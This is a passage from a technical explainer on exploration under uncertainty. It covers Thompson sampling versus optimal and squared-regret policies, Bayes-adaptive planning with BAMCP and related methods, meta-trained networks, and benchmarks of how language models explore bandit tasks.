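In the example with the naming arm, a swap can produce a real world in which two of the 101 arms give a reward of 1, or none does. The prior rules out both, so the new pair of worlds is less likely than the old one and the argument fails. Thompson sampling can therefore make 50 times as many mistakes as the optimal policy in this example without contradicting the theorem.

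### Mistakes and lost reward

In the theorem, pulling an arm slightly worse than the best one counts as a mistake just as much as pulling a useless arm. If every mistake lost the same amount of reward, the factor of 2 would apply to regret as well. With the all-or-nothing treatment, for example, every mistake loses half a cure, so Thompson sampling's regret in a long trial is 0.6 cures, compared with 0.3 for the optimal policy.

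When the costs differ, there is no such limit. Suppose treatment 1 cures 50% of patients, treatment 2 is equally likely to cure 51% or nobody, and there is only one patient. Any choice is a mistake with probability 1/2. Giving treatment 1 has an expected regret of 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 cures. Thompson sampling gives treatment 2 half the time, and its expected regret is

$$0.25 \times 0.01 + 0.25 \times 0.50 = 0.1275,$$

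more than 25 times as much. If the better version of treatment 2 cured 50.1% instead of 51%, the ratio would be about 250.

Thompson sampling can over-explore for much longer when there are many arms. Suppose each of 1,000 arms has a fixed reward, drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and one pull reveals it. With 100 rounds, a simple rule is to try new arms until one gives more than 0.9 and then stay with it. This takes ten tries on average and earns about 90.5. Thompson sampling earns only about 52 because it nearly always samples a value above the best reward found so far for at least one of the 900 or more untried arms, and so keeps trying new ones. Both rules pull an arm other than the best in well over 90 of the 100 rounds, so counting those pulls hardly distinguishes them.

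*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) illustrates the same weakness with a gambler who plays a many-armed machine while waiting for friends. A gambler who expects to make fewer plays than there are arms does better to settle for the best of the first few. In *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, Russo and Van Roy (2018) modify Thompson sampling to look for an arm that is good enough and takes less information to find. They prove that in problems with infinitely many arms, and in some with linear rewards, the benefit over ordinary Thompson sampling can be arbitrarily large.

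Thompson sampling does much better when the horizon is long enough to test every arm thoroughly. *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (2016) reports simulations with 5 to 20 arms, uniform priors and horizons of up to 20,000 rounds. For $K$ arms, the Bayesian regret of Thompson sampling grew at close to the lowest possible asymptotic rate, $\frac{K-1}{K+1}\ln^2 T$. The paper therefore conjectures that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in the Bayesian sense, which would mean that the ratio of its regret to the optimal policy's approaches 1 as the horizon grows. The simulations also showed additional regret that did not grow with the horizon but rose considerably with the number of arms.

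### Squared regret

The factor-of-2 theorem limits how far Thompson sampling can be from the best policy but gives no method for improving Thompson sampling. Qu and colleagues look for an objective that Thompson sampling comes close to optimising. They want one that, unlike a finite-horizon objective, does not depend on the number of rounds left and, unlike a discounted objective, does not lead to incomplete learning.

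Let $q$ be the probabilities with which a policy pulls each arm at belief $b$, and let $r(q; b)$ be the expected regret of the next round. Qu and colleagues minimise the expected sum of $r^2$ over an infinite number of rounds. The sum of $r$ itself would usually be infinite, but squaring makes small values much smaller, just as $1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots$ grows without limit while $1 + \frac14 + \frac19 + \dots$ does not. If $S$ is the expected sum of squares, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

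$$\text{Bayesian regret over } T \text{ rounds} \;\le\; \sqrt{S\,T} .$$

If a policy has a finite $S$, its average regret per round therefore shrinks to zero. Thompson sampling has a finite $S$, by Russo and Van Roy's information-theoretic bound. The policy with the smallest $S$ has the best guarantee of this form at every horizon, although its actual regret may not be the lowest at any horizon. Powers above 2 would give a weaker guarantee, and powers below 2 would make the sum infinite for some priors.

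The Bellman equation for this objective is

$$V(b) = \min_q \Big[ r(q; b)^2 + \sum_a q_a\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(b') \mid b, a\big] \Big].$$

The squared term makes the expression quadratic in the probabilities of choosing each arm, unlike the equation for expected reward, so a mixture of arms can be strictly better than any single arm. The policy that minimises squared regret is therefore often randomised, like Thompson sampling.

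### Uncertainty and tension

Qu and colleagues show that, with two arms, both policies solve the same kind of problem in every round. Let $x$ be the expected reward of the next round, which lies between the two posterior means. Both choose $x$ to minimise

$$\big(\mathbb{E}[\max(\theta_1, \theta_2) \mid b] - x\big)^2 + \nu(b)\, x .$$

The first term favours a high immediate reward. The second is a charge on that reward, so a larger $\nu$ means more exploration. The two policies differ only in how they set $\nu$. For Thompson sampling, it is

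$$\nu_{\text{TS}}(b) = \mathrm{Cov}\big(\theta_1 - \theta_2,\ \mathrm{sign}(\theta_1 - \theta_2)\big),$$

which measures uncertainty. It is large when the doctor is unsure which arm is better and the difference between them may be large. For the policy that minimises squared regret, when the posterior means differ, it is

$$\nu_{\text{opt}}(b) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{\mathbb{E}[V(b') \mid b, 1] - \mathbb{E}[V(b') \mid b, 2]}{\mathbb{E}[\theta_1 \mid b] - \mathbb{E}[\theta_2 \mid b]}\right\},$$

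which Qu and colleagues call tension. It is positive only if one arm has the higher expected reward while the other does more to reduce future squared regret.

In the all-or-nothing example, the expected value of the better treatment is 0.7, and the average reward $x$ can be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.5. The uncertainty is 0.48, which puts the minimum at $x = 0.7 - 0.48/2 = 0.46$. Thompson sampling gets this average by giving treatment 1 with probability 60% and treatment 2 with probability 40%. The tension is 0.9, which would put the minimum at $0.7 - 0.9/2 = 0.25$, but $x$ cannot go below 0.4, so the other policy gives treatment 2 for certain.

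An agent can also be uncertain without having to choose between earning reward and learning. Qu and colleagues consider two arms. The belief about the first arm's mean reward is centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 10, and the belief about the second's is centred on −1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The first arm has the higher expected reward and is also the one worth learning about. Thompson sampling still pulls the second arm 42% of the time, which lowers expected reward and teaches the agent almost nothing.

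With one known arm, the policy that minimises squared regret has a simple formula. If $\theta$ is the amount by which the unknown arm's mean exceeds the known one's, the policy pulls the unknown arm with probability

$$\min\left\{\frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(\theta, 0) \mid b]}{\big|\mathbb{E}[\theta \mid b]\big|},\ 1\right\}.$$

If the belief about $\theta$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, this probability is 1 whenever $\mu/\sigma$ is at least about −0.276. The doctor should therefore try the unknown treatment with probability 1 if it looks worse by no more than about 0.276 standard deviations. Under Thompson sampling, the probability of trying it changes gradually with $\mu/\sigma$, without such a threshold.

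| $\mu/\sigma$ | Thompson sampling pulls the unknown arm | Minimising squared regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 100% |
| −0.2 | 42% | 100% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 40% |
| −1 | 16% | 8% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 0.4% |

By this standard, Thompson sampling explores too little when exploring sacrifices little reward and too much when it sacrifices a lot. Multiplying $\nu_{\text{TS}}$ by a constant does not fix this. Qu and colleagues prove that for any constant other than 1, there is a prior under which the policy commits to one arm forever even though the other may be better.

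### One step of policy improvement

Policy improvement, a standard technique from dynamic programming, does better. One first calculates the squared regret that Thompson sampling would accumulate from each belief, then substitutes these values for $V(b')$ on the right-hand side of the Bellman equation and chooses the probabilities that minimise it. The new policy optimises the current choice on the assumption that Thompson sampling will make all the later ones. Its squared regret is never higher than Thompson sampling's.

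In the all-or-nothing example, Thompson sampling has an expected regret of 0.24 per patient until it tries treatment 2, which takes 2.5 patients on average. Its total squared regret is 2.5 × 0.24² = 0.144. If the new policy gives treatment 2 with probability $q$, the quantity to minimise is

$$(0.2 + 0.1q)^2 + 0.144\,(1 - q).$$

This falls from 0.184 at $q = 0$ to 0.09 at $q = 1$, so the new policy tries treatment 2 immediately. One step reaches the optimum in this case.

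With two unknown success rates there is no simple formula, so Qu and colleagues computed the policies approximately by treating an arm's rate as known once it had enough results. They simulated 200,000 trials with uniform priors. After 20 rounds, the policy that minimises squared regret had 30% less ordinary regret than Thompson sampling. A single improvement step closed about 90% of this gap. Information-directed sampling performed almost the same as the policy that minimises squared regret.

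These comparisons do not include the Bayes-optimal policy for 20 rounds. In the simulations by Min and colleagues with the same priors and 200 rounds, the Bayes-optimal policy had 35% less regret than Thompson sampling. The horizons differ, but the two figures suggest that much of Thompson sampling's excess regret can be removed without knowing the number of rounds.

With more than two arms, the improvement step also changes which arms can be pulled in a given round. Thompson sampling gives every arm that might be best some chance of a pull, but the improved policy needs to mix at most two arms, because two are enough to reach a given expected reward at the lowest expected future squared regret. However, the step requires Thompson sampling's squared regret from every belief that the next pull could lead to, and the number of beliefs grows very fast with the number of arms. Qu and colleagues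 suggest approximating these values with a neural network but leave this to future work.

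## From bandits to environments with unknown dynamics, 1967 to 2026

Pulling a bandit's arm changes only the decision-maker's belief, but in many problems an action also changes the world. For example, a farmer who does not know how planting affects the soil both alters the field and learns about the soil by planting. The state must then include both the physical state $s$ and the belief $b$ about the unknown transition probabilities. This combined state is called a hyperstate. Martin studied such problems in 1967.

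### Transitions under an unknown environment

Suppose the rewards are known but the transition probabilities are not. The chance of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is then an average over the belief, and the observed move determines the new belief. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, write this with the full history in place of the belief. In terms of beliefs, it is

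$$P^+\big((s', b') \mid (s, b), a\big) = \begin{cases} \mathbb{E}_b\big[P(s' \mid s, a)\big] & \text{if } b' \text{ is the posterior after the move } s, a, s', \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Writing $b_{s,a,s'}$ for that posterior, the Bellman equation becomes

$$V(s,b) = \max_a \Big\{ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}_b\big[P(s' \mid s,a)\big]\, V(s', b_{s,a,s'}) \Big\}.$$

The Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. It has one positive parameter for each outcome. The predicted probability of an outcome is its parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters, and each observation adds 1 to the parameter of the outcome that occurred.

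Suppose a fertile field may be fertile, tired or exhausted after planting, and the farmer starts with a Dirichlet(1,1,1) belief, which predicts each outcome with probability 1/3. If the farmer plants and the field becomes tired, the belief becomes Dirichlet(1,2,1), and the predictions for the next time the farmer plants a fertile field are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Planting the tired field would teach the farmer only about tired soil, so the farmer must let the field recover before repeating the first experiment. A doctor can try either treatment on any patient, but the field's current state limits which experiments the farmer can run.

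The belief can also be very large. A trial of two treatments needs four counts, but a grid with 25 cells and four directions of movement needs 25 × 4 × 25 = 2,500 if there is a separate Dirichlet belief for every state and action.

### Why no index survives

The Gittins index theorem requires that pulling one arm leave the others unchanged. An action that moves the decision-maker changes how difficult the other options are to reach, so an option no longer has a value independent of the others.

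Suppose a prospector can earn 1 a day at a camp, with $\gamma = 0.9$, for a discounted total of 10. Six days' walk away is a site that pays either 3 a day or nothing, with equal probability, and the prospector will see which on arrival. Counting the walk back if the site is worthless, the trip is worth

$$0.9^6\,\big(0.5 \times 30 + 0.5 \times 0.9^6 \times 10\big) \approx 9.4,$$

so the prospector should stay at the camp. Now add a second, independent site of the same kind, also six days from the camp but only one day from the first. A prospector who finds nothing at the first site can try the second before going home, and the trip is worth about 12.2. Neither site justifies the journey alone, but together they do. A rule that scored each site separately against the camp would never send the prospector out.

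The example also shows why exploration may require planning many steps ahead. The first five days of walking produce neither gold nor information, so one-step lookahead, which counts only the information gained from the next action, would assign no value to setting out. The walk is worthwhile only as part of a plan that includes the arrival and what the prospector will do afterwards.

### Searching with sampled environments

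Solving the Bellman equation over all hyperstates is hopeless in most problems, but the decision-maker needs only a good action for the current one. Guez, Silver and Dayan's method, Bayes-adaptive Monte Carlo planning (BAMCP), looks for it by simulating possible futures. It builds a tree whose branches are histories of actions and resulting states. Each simulation goes as follows:

1. Draw one complete environment from the current belief.
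2. Move down the tree, choosing at each history $h$ the action with the highest score $Q(h,a) + c\sqrt{\ln N(h)/N(h,a)}$. Here $Q$ is the average discounted reward that followed this action in earlier simulations, $N$ counts visits, and $c$ is a constant. The drawn environment determines each next state.
3. On reaching a history that is not yet in the tree, add it, and finish the simulation with a simple default policy in the same environment.
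4. Update the averages for every action taken along the way.

When time runs out, the planner takes the action with the highest average return at the top of the tree, observes the real outcome, updates the belief and starts a new search.

Beliefs should change as imagined results arrive, but the method never has to apply Bayes' rule inside the tree, because the simulations that reach each branch already follow the correct posterior. Of 1,000 simulations that begin with the treatment that cures either everyone (with probability 0.4) or nobody, about 400 contain a version that works, and these all continue down the branch for a cure. The rest contain a version that does not work and continue down the other branch. Similarly, if a cure rate has a uniform prior, a simulation with rate $p$ reaches the "cured" branch with probability $p$, so the rates on that branch have density $2p$, which is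 Beta(2,1), the correct posterior.

Guez and colleagues proved that this holds throughout the tree and that, with enough simulations, the estimated values converge to the Bayes-optimal ones, up to the error from cutting off distant rewards. The theorem does not give the number of simulations needed, and in some problems the estimates can remain misleading for a long time. They checked the method on bandits, where the Gittins index gives the right answer. Convergence was slow with $\gamma = 0.95$, a sure reward of 0.5 and an alternative with belief Beta(17,19). The index of the alternative is 0.5044, so a wrong choice reduces the total reward of about 10 by only about 0.004.

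Sampling only at the top of the search tree saves a lot of work when updating the belief takes a lot of computation. Drawing each transition probability only when a simulation needs it saves more, and made the search 35 times faster in one maze.

The same search can handle tasks that are hard to describe as a sum of rewards, such as "collect a sample, return to base, and never enter the crater". *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) adds a third component to the state that records how much of the task is done. The planner stops a simulation as soon as the task becomes impossible. In their experiments, it clearly outperformed ordinary BAMCP at completing such tasks.

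### One environment or many

Thompson sampling also draws an environment from the belief, but it acts as if that environment were the true one. BAMCP uses each draw only to simulate outcomes, and it chooses actions that do well on average over all the draws consistent with the history.

The difference matters even in the all-or-nothing example with two patients left. Suppose a planner solved each drawn environment separately and averaged the results. It would value starting with the ordinary treatment, which cures half of patients, at 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2 cures, because in every draw the second patient would get whichever treatment was truly better. But a doctor who started this way would learn nothing from the first patient and could expect only 1.0 cures. BAMCP gets this right because simulations with the same history share one node in the search tree, and so must share their later choices.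 It values starting with the all-or-nothing treatment at 1.1 cures and chooses it.

When actions change the state, Thompson sampling can also abandon a plan before completing it. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2014) describes a corridor with a reward at one end, equally likely to be the left or the right. The agent starts in the middle, $x$ steps from each end, and learns nothing until it reaches one of them. The Bayes-optimal policy picks a direction and keeps to it, which takes $x$ steps if the guess is right and $3x$ if it is wrong, for an average of $2x$. Thompson sampling draws a new environment at every step, so it moves left or right at random and takes an average of $x^2$ steps to reach either end. If the reward is at the other end, it then walks the whole corridor. With $x = 10$, the averages are 20 steps for the optimal policy and 110 for Thompson sampling.

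Following each draw for several steps before drawing again solves the corridor problem, but it makes the agent slower to react to what it observes.

The 2012 experiments compared BAMCP with other Bayesian methods on four standard problems. The table gives the average total reward of each method at its best setting, with at most 0.25 to 1.5 seconds of planning per step.

| Method | Double loop | 5×5 grid | 10×10 grid | Maze |
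|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMCP | 387.6 | 72.9 | 32.7 | 965.2 |
| BFS3: tree search with upper and lower bounds | 382.2 | 66 | 10.4 | 240.9 |
| SBOSS: several draws, combined optimistically | 371.5 | 59.3 | 21.8 | 671.3 |
| BEB: average environment plus a bonus | 386 | 67.5 | 10 | 184.6 |
| Bayesian DP: one draw, as in Thompson sampling | 377 | – | – | – |

The differences are small in the double loop, which has nine states, and large in the maze, which has 264 states and gives no reward until the agent has made a long sequence of moves. The result for one draw comes from an earlier paper that set no time limit, so the table gives little evidence of how Thompson sampling would do in the larger problems.

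The 2014 experiment compares the two directly on real data. An agent sees descriptions of mushrooms one at a time and decides whether to eat each mushroom. Eating an edible mushroom earns 5, eating a poisonous one loses 15, and ignoring a mushroom earns 0. About 52% of the 8,124 mushrooms in the data are edible, so eating a random mushroom loses 4.6 on average. The agent's prior assumes only that mushrooms come in an unknown number of kinds.

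With $\gamma = 0.97$ and no initial examples, BAMCP earned a positive discounted total. Thompson sampling with the same prior did worse, and although free examples helped it a great deal, it remained behind BAMCP. Guez and colleagues suspect that Thompson sampling is too optimistic. In their model, a draw settles whether a mushroom is edible, so an agent using Thompson sampling that gives a mushroom a 60% chance of being edible eats it 60% of the time, even though eating it loses 3 on average before any value from learning. Following each draw for longer made the results worse.

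### Actions that teach nothing

Thompson sampling does much better when acting well keeps producing evidence. *Thompson Sampling for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes with Uninformative Actions* (Gimelfarb and Kim, 2023) studies problems in which some actions reveal nothing about the unknown parameter. Its main example is a manager who decides each period whether to open or close a queue. Each customer who joins pays a toll, and each waiting customer costs the manager something. The manager does not know how often customers arrive and cannot see arrivals while the queue is closed.

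A manager who left the queue closed would never learn the arrival rate. But if the toll covers the expected cost of serving a single customer, opening the queue when it is empty is optimal at any arrival rate. Thompson sampling follows a policy that is optimal for some possible rate, so it always opens an empty queue and keeps learning.

The theorem generalises this to problems with a finite number of possible parameter values and a state in which the optimal action is informative under every one of them, provided the agent keeps returning to that state often enough. The expected posterior probability of the wrong parameter values then falls exponentially, and average regret per round is of order $1/T$. Total regret therefore stays below a fixed bound, whereas in the bandits that Lai and Robbins studied it must grow like $\ln T$. The difference arises because the best arm of a bandit may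 reveal nothing about the others. In the all-or-nothing example, the ordinary treatment is best under one hypothesis but provides no evidence about the other treatment, so the assumption that the optimal action is always informative fails.

The bound describes the long run, and its constants depend on the problem, so it does not rule out a slow start like the one in the corridor.

### Planning with the average environment

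Planning as if the belief would never change takes less computation. The agent solves the environment whose transition probabilities are the averages under its current belief, takes one action, updates the belief and solves again. This corresponds to the greedy policy in a bandit and ignores the value of information, so many methods add a bonus for unfamiliar actions.

Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, argue that a bonus added to an unreliable estimate of the reward is still unreliable. They use a weighted average instead. If $r$ is the estimated reward, $E$ a measure of uncertainty about the action, and $E_{\max}$ its largest value, the agent plans with the reward

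$$\Big(1 - \frac{E}{E_{\max}}\Big)\, r + \frac{E}{E_{\max}}\, E .$$

Suppose $E_{\max} = 1$. For an unfamiliar action with $E = 0.8$, increasing the estimate $r$ from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the planning reward only from 0.66 to 0.82. Once $E$ has fallen to 0.1, the same change raises it from 0.10 to 0.82. The agent therefore mostly ignores its reward estimates until it has some evidence for them.

Ma and Lee prove that, for common priors, including Dirichlet priors on the transitions, regret in long runs is at most of order $\sqrt{SAT}/(1-\gamma)^{1.5}$, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. No algorithm can guarantee that regret grows more slowly, apart from logarithmic factors. The table gives average total rewards over 1,000 steps in two small benchmarks, each run 500 times.

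| Method | Chain | Double loop |
|---|---|---|
| Average environment, no bonus | 3,078 | 233 |
| Posterior sampling (Thompson sampling) | 3,158 | 377 |
| BEB | 3,430 | 386 |
| EUBRL | 3,473 | 395 |

The first row shows how much an agent loses by ignoring the value of information. EUBRL's advantage over other bonuses is smaller. On the chain, another method with a variance-based bonus scored 3,465, which is within the margin of error. EUBRL's lead grew in larger problems with rare rewards.

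EUBRL also scored higher in the double loop (395) than BAMCP did in the 2012 tests (387.6). This is not evidence against Bayes-optimal planning, because BAMCP is designed to maximise discounted reward averaged over a prior, while the score measures undiscounted reward in one particular environment.

A bonus does not help an agent whose prior is confident and wrong. Ma and Lee construct a two-armed bandit in which the prior leaves so little uncertainty that the agent will very likely keep choosing the worse arm, for the same reason that the pessimistic seller never tested the higher price.

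### Networks that learn to explore

All these methods need an explicit belief. Another approach instead trains a neural network on many problems drawn from the prior, so that it learns both how to summarise the past and how to act on it. This is a form of meta-learning, or learning how to learn. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, regard the 2016 method RL² as the first landmark among the memory-based versions.

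The network receives its last action and the resulting reward, updates a list of numbers that serves as its memory, and outputs probabilities for the next action. At the start of each training problem, the computer draws the unknown parameters $\theta$ from the prior and clears the memory. The network never sees $\theta$. After many problems, the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights $w$ to increase

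$$J(w) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \text{prior}}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; \theta, w\Big].$$

The Bayes-optimal policy maximises this same average over a prior. If the network can represent that policy and training finds the best weights, the network will act Bayes-optimally. Training requires only a way to generate problems, so nobody has to program Bayes' rule or write the prior as a formula.

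When a network is trained on two-patient trials with the all-or-nothing treatment, it gets a higher average reward by trying that treatment first and switching if it fails than by always using the ordinary treatment. Training therefore favours experimenting and remembering the result, although the objective contains no reward for information.

To test whether meta-trained networks act Bayes-optimally in practice, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained networks on two-armed bandits with 20 rounds. They compared the networks' rewards with those of the Gittins policy, which is exactly optimal only when there is no last round. The ten networks trained for each kind of bandit earned almost the same as the Gittins policy. Networks from separate training runs behaved differently early in training but converged to similar behaviour.

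Mikulik and colleagues also looked for the belief in the network's memory. For success-or-failure rewards, they trained a second network to translate the counts of successes and failures into the first network's memory, and a third to translate the memory into counts. The actions produced from a translated memory were close to the original ones, so the memory apparently contained much the same information as the counts. The accuracy of the translation is weaker evidence by itself, because it was often no better when the first network was trained than when it was untrained.

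These problems had known solutions. The approach is more useful for problems whose optimum nobody can compute, but it is also harder to tell whether training has succeeded on them. The network may have too little memory, or training may stop at a mediocre policy. Even a perfectly trained network is Bayes-optimal only for the distribution of problems it was trained on.

*VariBASed* (de Vries, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to turn the history into an approximate belief and uses planning to help it choose actions. Before each action, a planner simulates possible futures, called particles, and updates the approximate belief along each. It repeatedly copies the promising futures and drops the others. The network then learns to imitate the planner's choices, so later searches start from a better policy.

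In a small grid with an unknown goal, increasing the search from 8 particles and one step to 32 particles and four steps improved the results considerably. When the task was to find the maximum of an unknown function, going from 8 to 32 particles made the results slightly worse. de Vries and colleagues suggest that the randomness of a smaller search helped the agent explore. They also ran a version of RL² without planning, but it failed to learn, perhaps because of poor tuning, so the experiments do not show how the method compares with a well-trained network that acts without planning.

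### How language models explore

A language model can also use earlier results to choose its next action, because they are in the text it reads. But predicting text is not the same as maximising reward over bandits drawn from a prior, so the argument for meta-trained networks gives no reason to expect language models to explore Bayes-optimally. According to the review in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), Krishnamurthy and colleagues found in 2024 that language models rarely explored reliably, and Nie and colleagues showed in 2025 that training them on the choices of bandit algorithms, among other methods, could improve their exploration.

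In *DORA Explorer*, Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026) measured the problem in a small model, Llama-3.1 8B, on a 500-round bandit with success-or-failure rewards. They ran the model 20 times at each temperature setting and the standard algorithms 1,000 times.

| Policy | Regret | Pulls of the best arm | Runs that never pulled it in the second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 17.6 | 82% | 1% |
| Thompson sampling | 25.7 | 74% | 0% |
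| Llama with DORA | 28.7 | 70% | 0% |
| Llama, temperature 1.5 | 34.6 | 68% | 0% |
| Greedy | 48.5 | 52% | 47% |
| Llama, temperature 1 | 86.9 | 13% | 85% |
| Llama, temperature 0 | 90.0 | 10% | 90% |

At temperature 0, the model did much worse than the greedy policy. The figures are consistent with the model settling on one arm almost immediately, and with that arm being the best one in only 2 of the 20 runs. A higher temperature helped but also produced more invalid answers, because temperature adds randomness to individual words rather than to the choice of arm. DORA prompts the model for several possible actions and picks among them at random, with less randomness as the last round approaches. This brought the regret close to Thompson sampling's, even though DORA does not estimate the arms' success rates.

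The names of the arms can affect a model's choices more than the rewards do. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three models a choice of three arms with fixed rewards of 75, 50 and 25. One version correctly labelled the arms "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", another swapped the first and last labels, and a third used random strings of characters. The table gives regret in a clothing recommendation task, on a scale from 0 (always choosing the best arm) to 1 (always choosing the worst).

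| Model | Correct labels | Random strings | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

UCB1, which does not use labels, scored 0.15. A label can be reasonable evidence about an arm, and a Bayesian would include it in the prior. But OLMo kept choosing the arm called "Highest" although it gave the lowest rewards, and never collected the evidence that would have corrected the mistake. Gemini was much less sensitive to rank labels, but its regret rose to 0.56 when the labels were misleading descriptions of the clothes. Each figure comes from only ten runs. Austin and colleagues also found that the models explored more when subtracting 100 from every reward made all the rewards negative, even though this leaves the differences between the arms unchanged.

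Neither study compares the models with a Bayes-optimal policy. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) does so in a related task. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, during which some buttons may be temporarily unavailable, and then names the biased one. The presses earn nothing, so the player never has to give up reward to gain information, unlike in a bandit. After one red result, the probability that the pressed button is the biased one rises from 25% to 37.5%.

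Exact dynamic programming over beliefs shows that the best plan is to always press the available button most likely to be biased. This plan succeeds in 67.8% of games on average. The 46 people who completed the experiment succeeded in about 61%, and the best language model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well as they did.

Guiomar and colleagues separated two sources of error: choosing uninformative buttons and drawing the wrong conclusion from the results. Letting the models reason at length reduced the loss from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points on average, but the loss from poor button choices by only 3.0. Several models then drew conclusions at least as well as people did, but every model lost more than people did through its choice of buttons.
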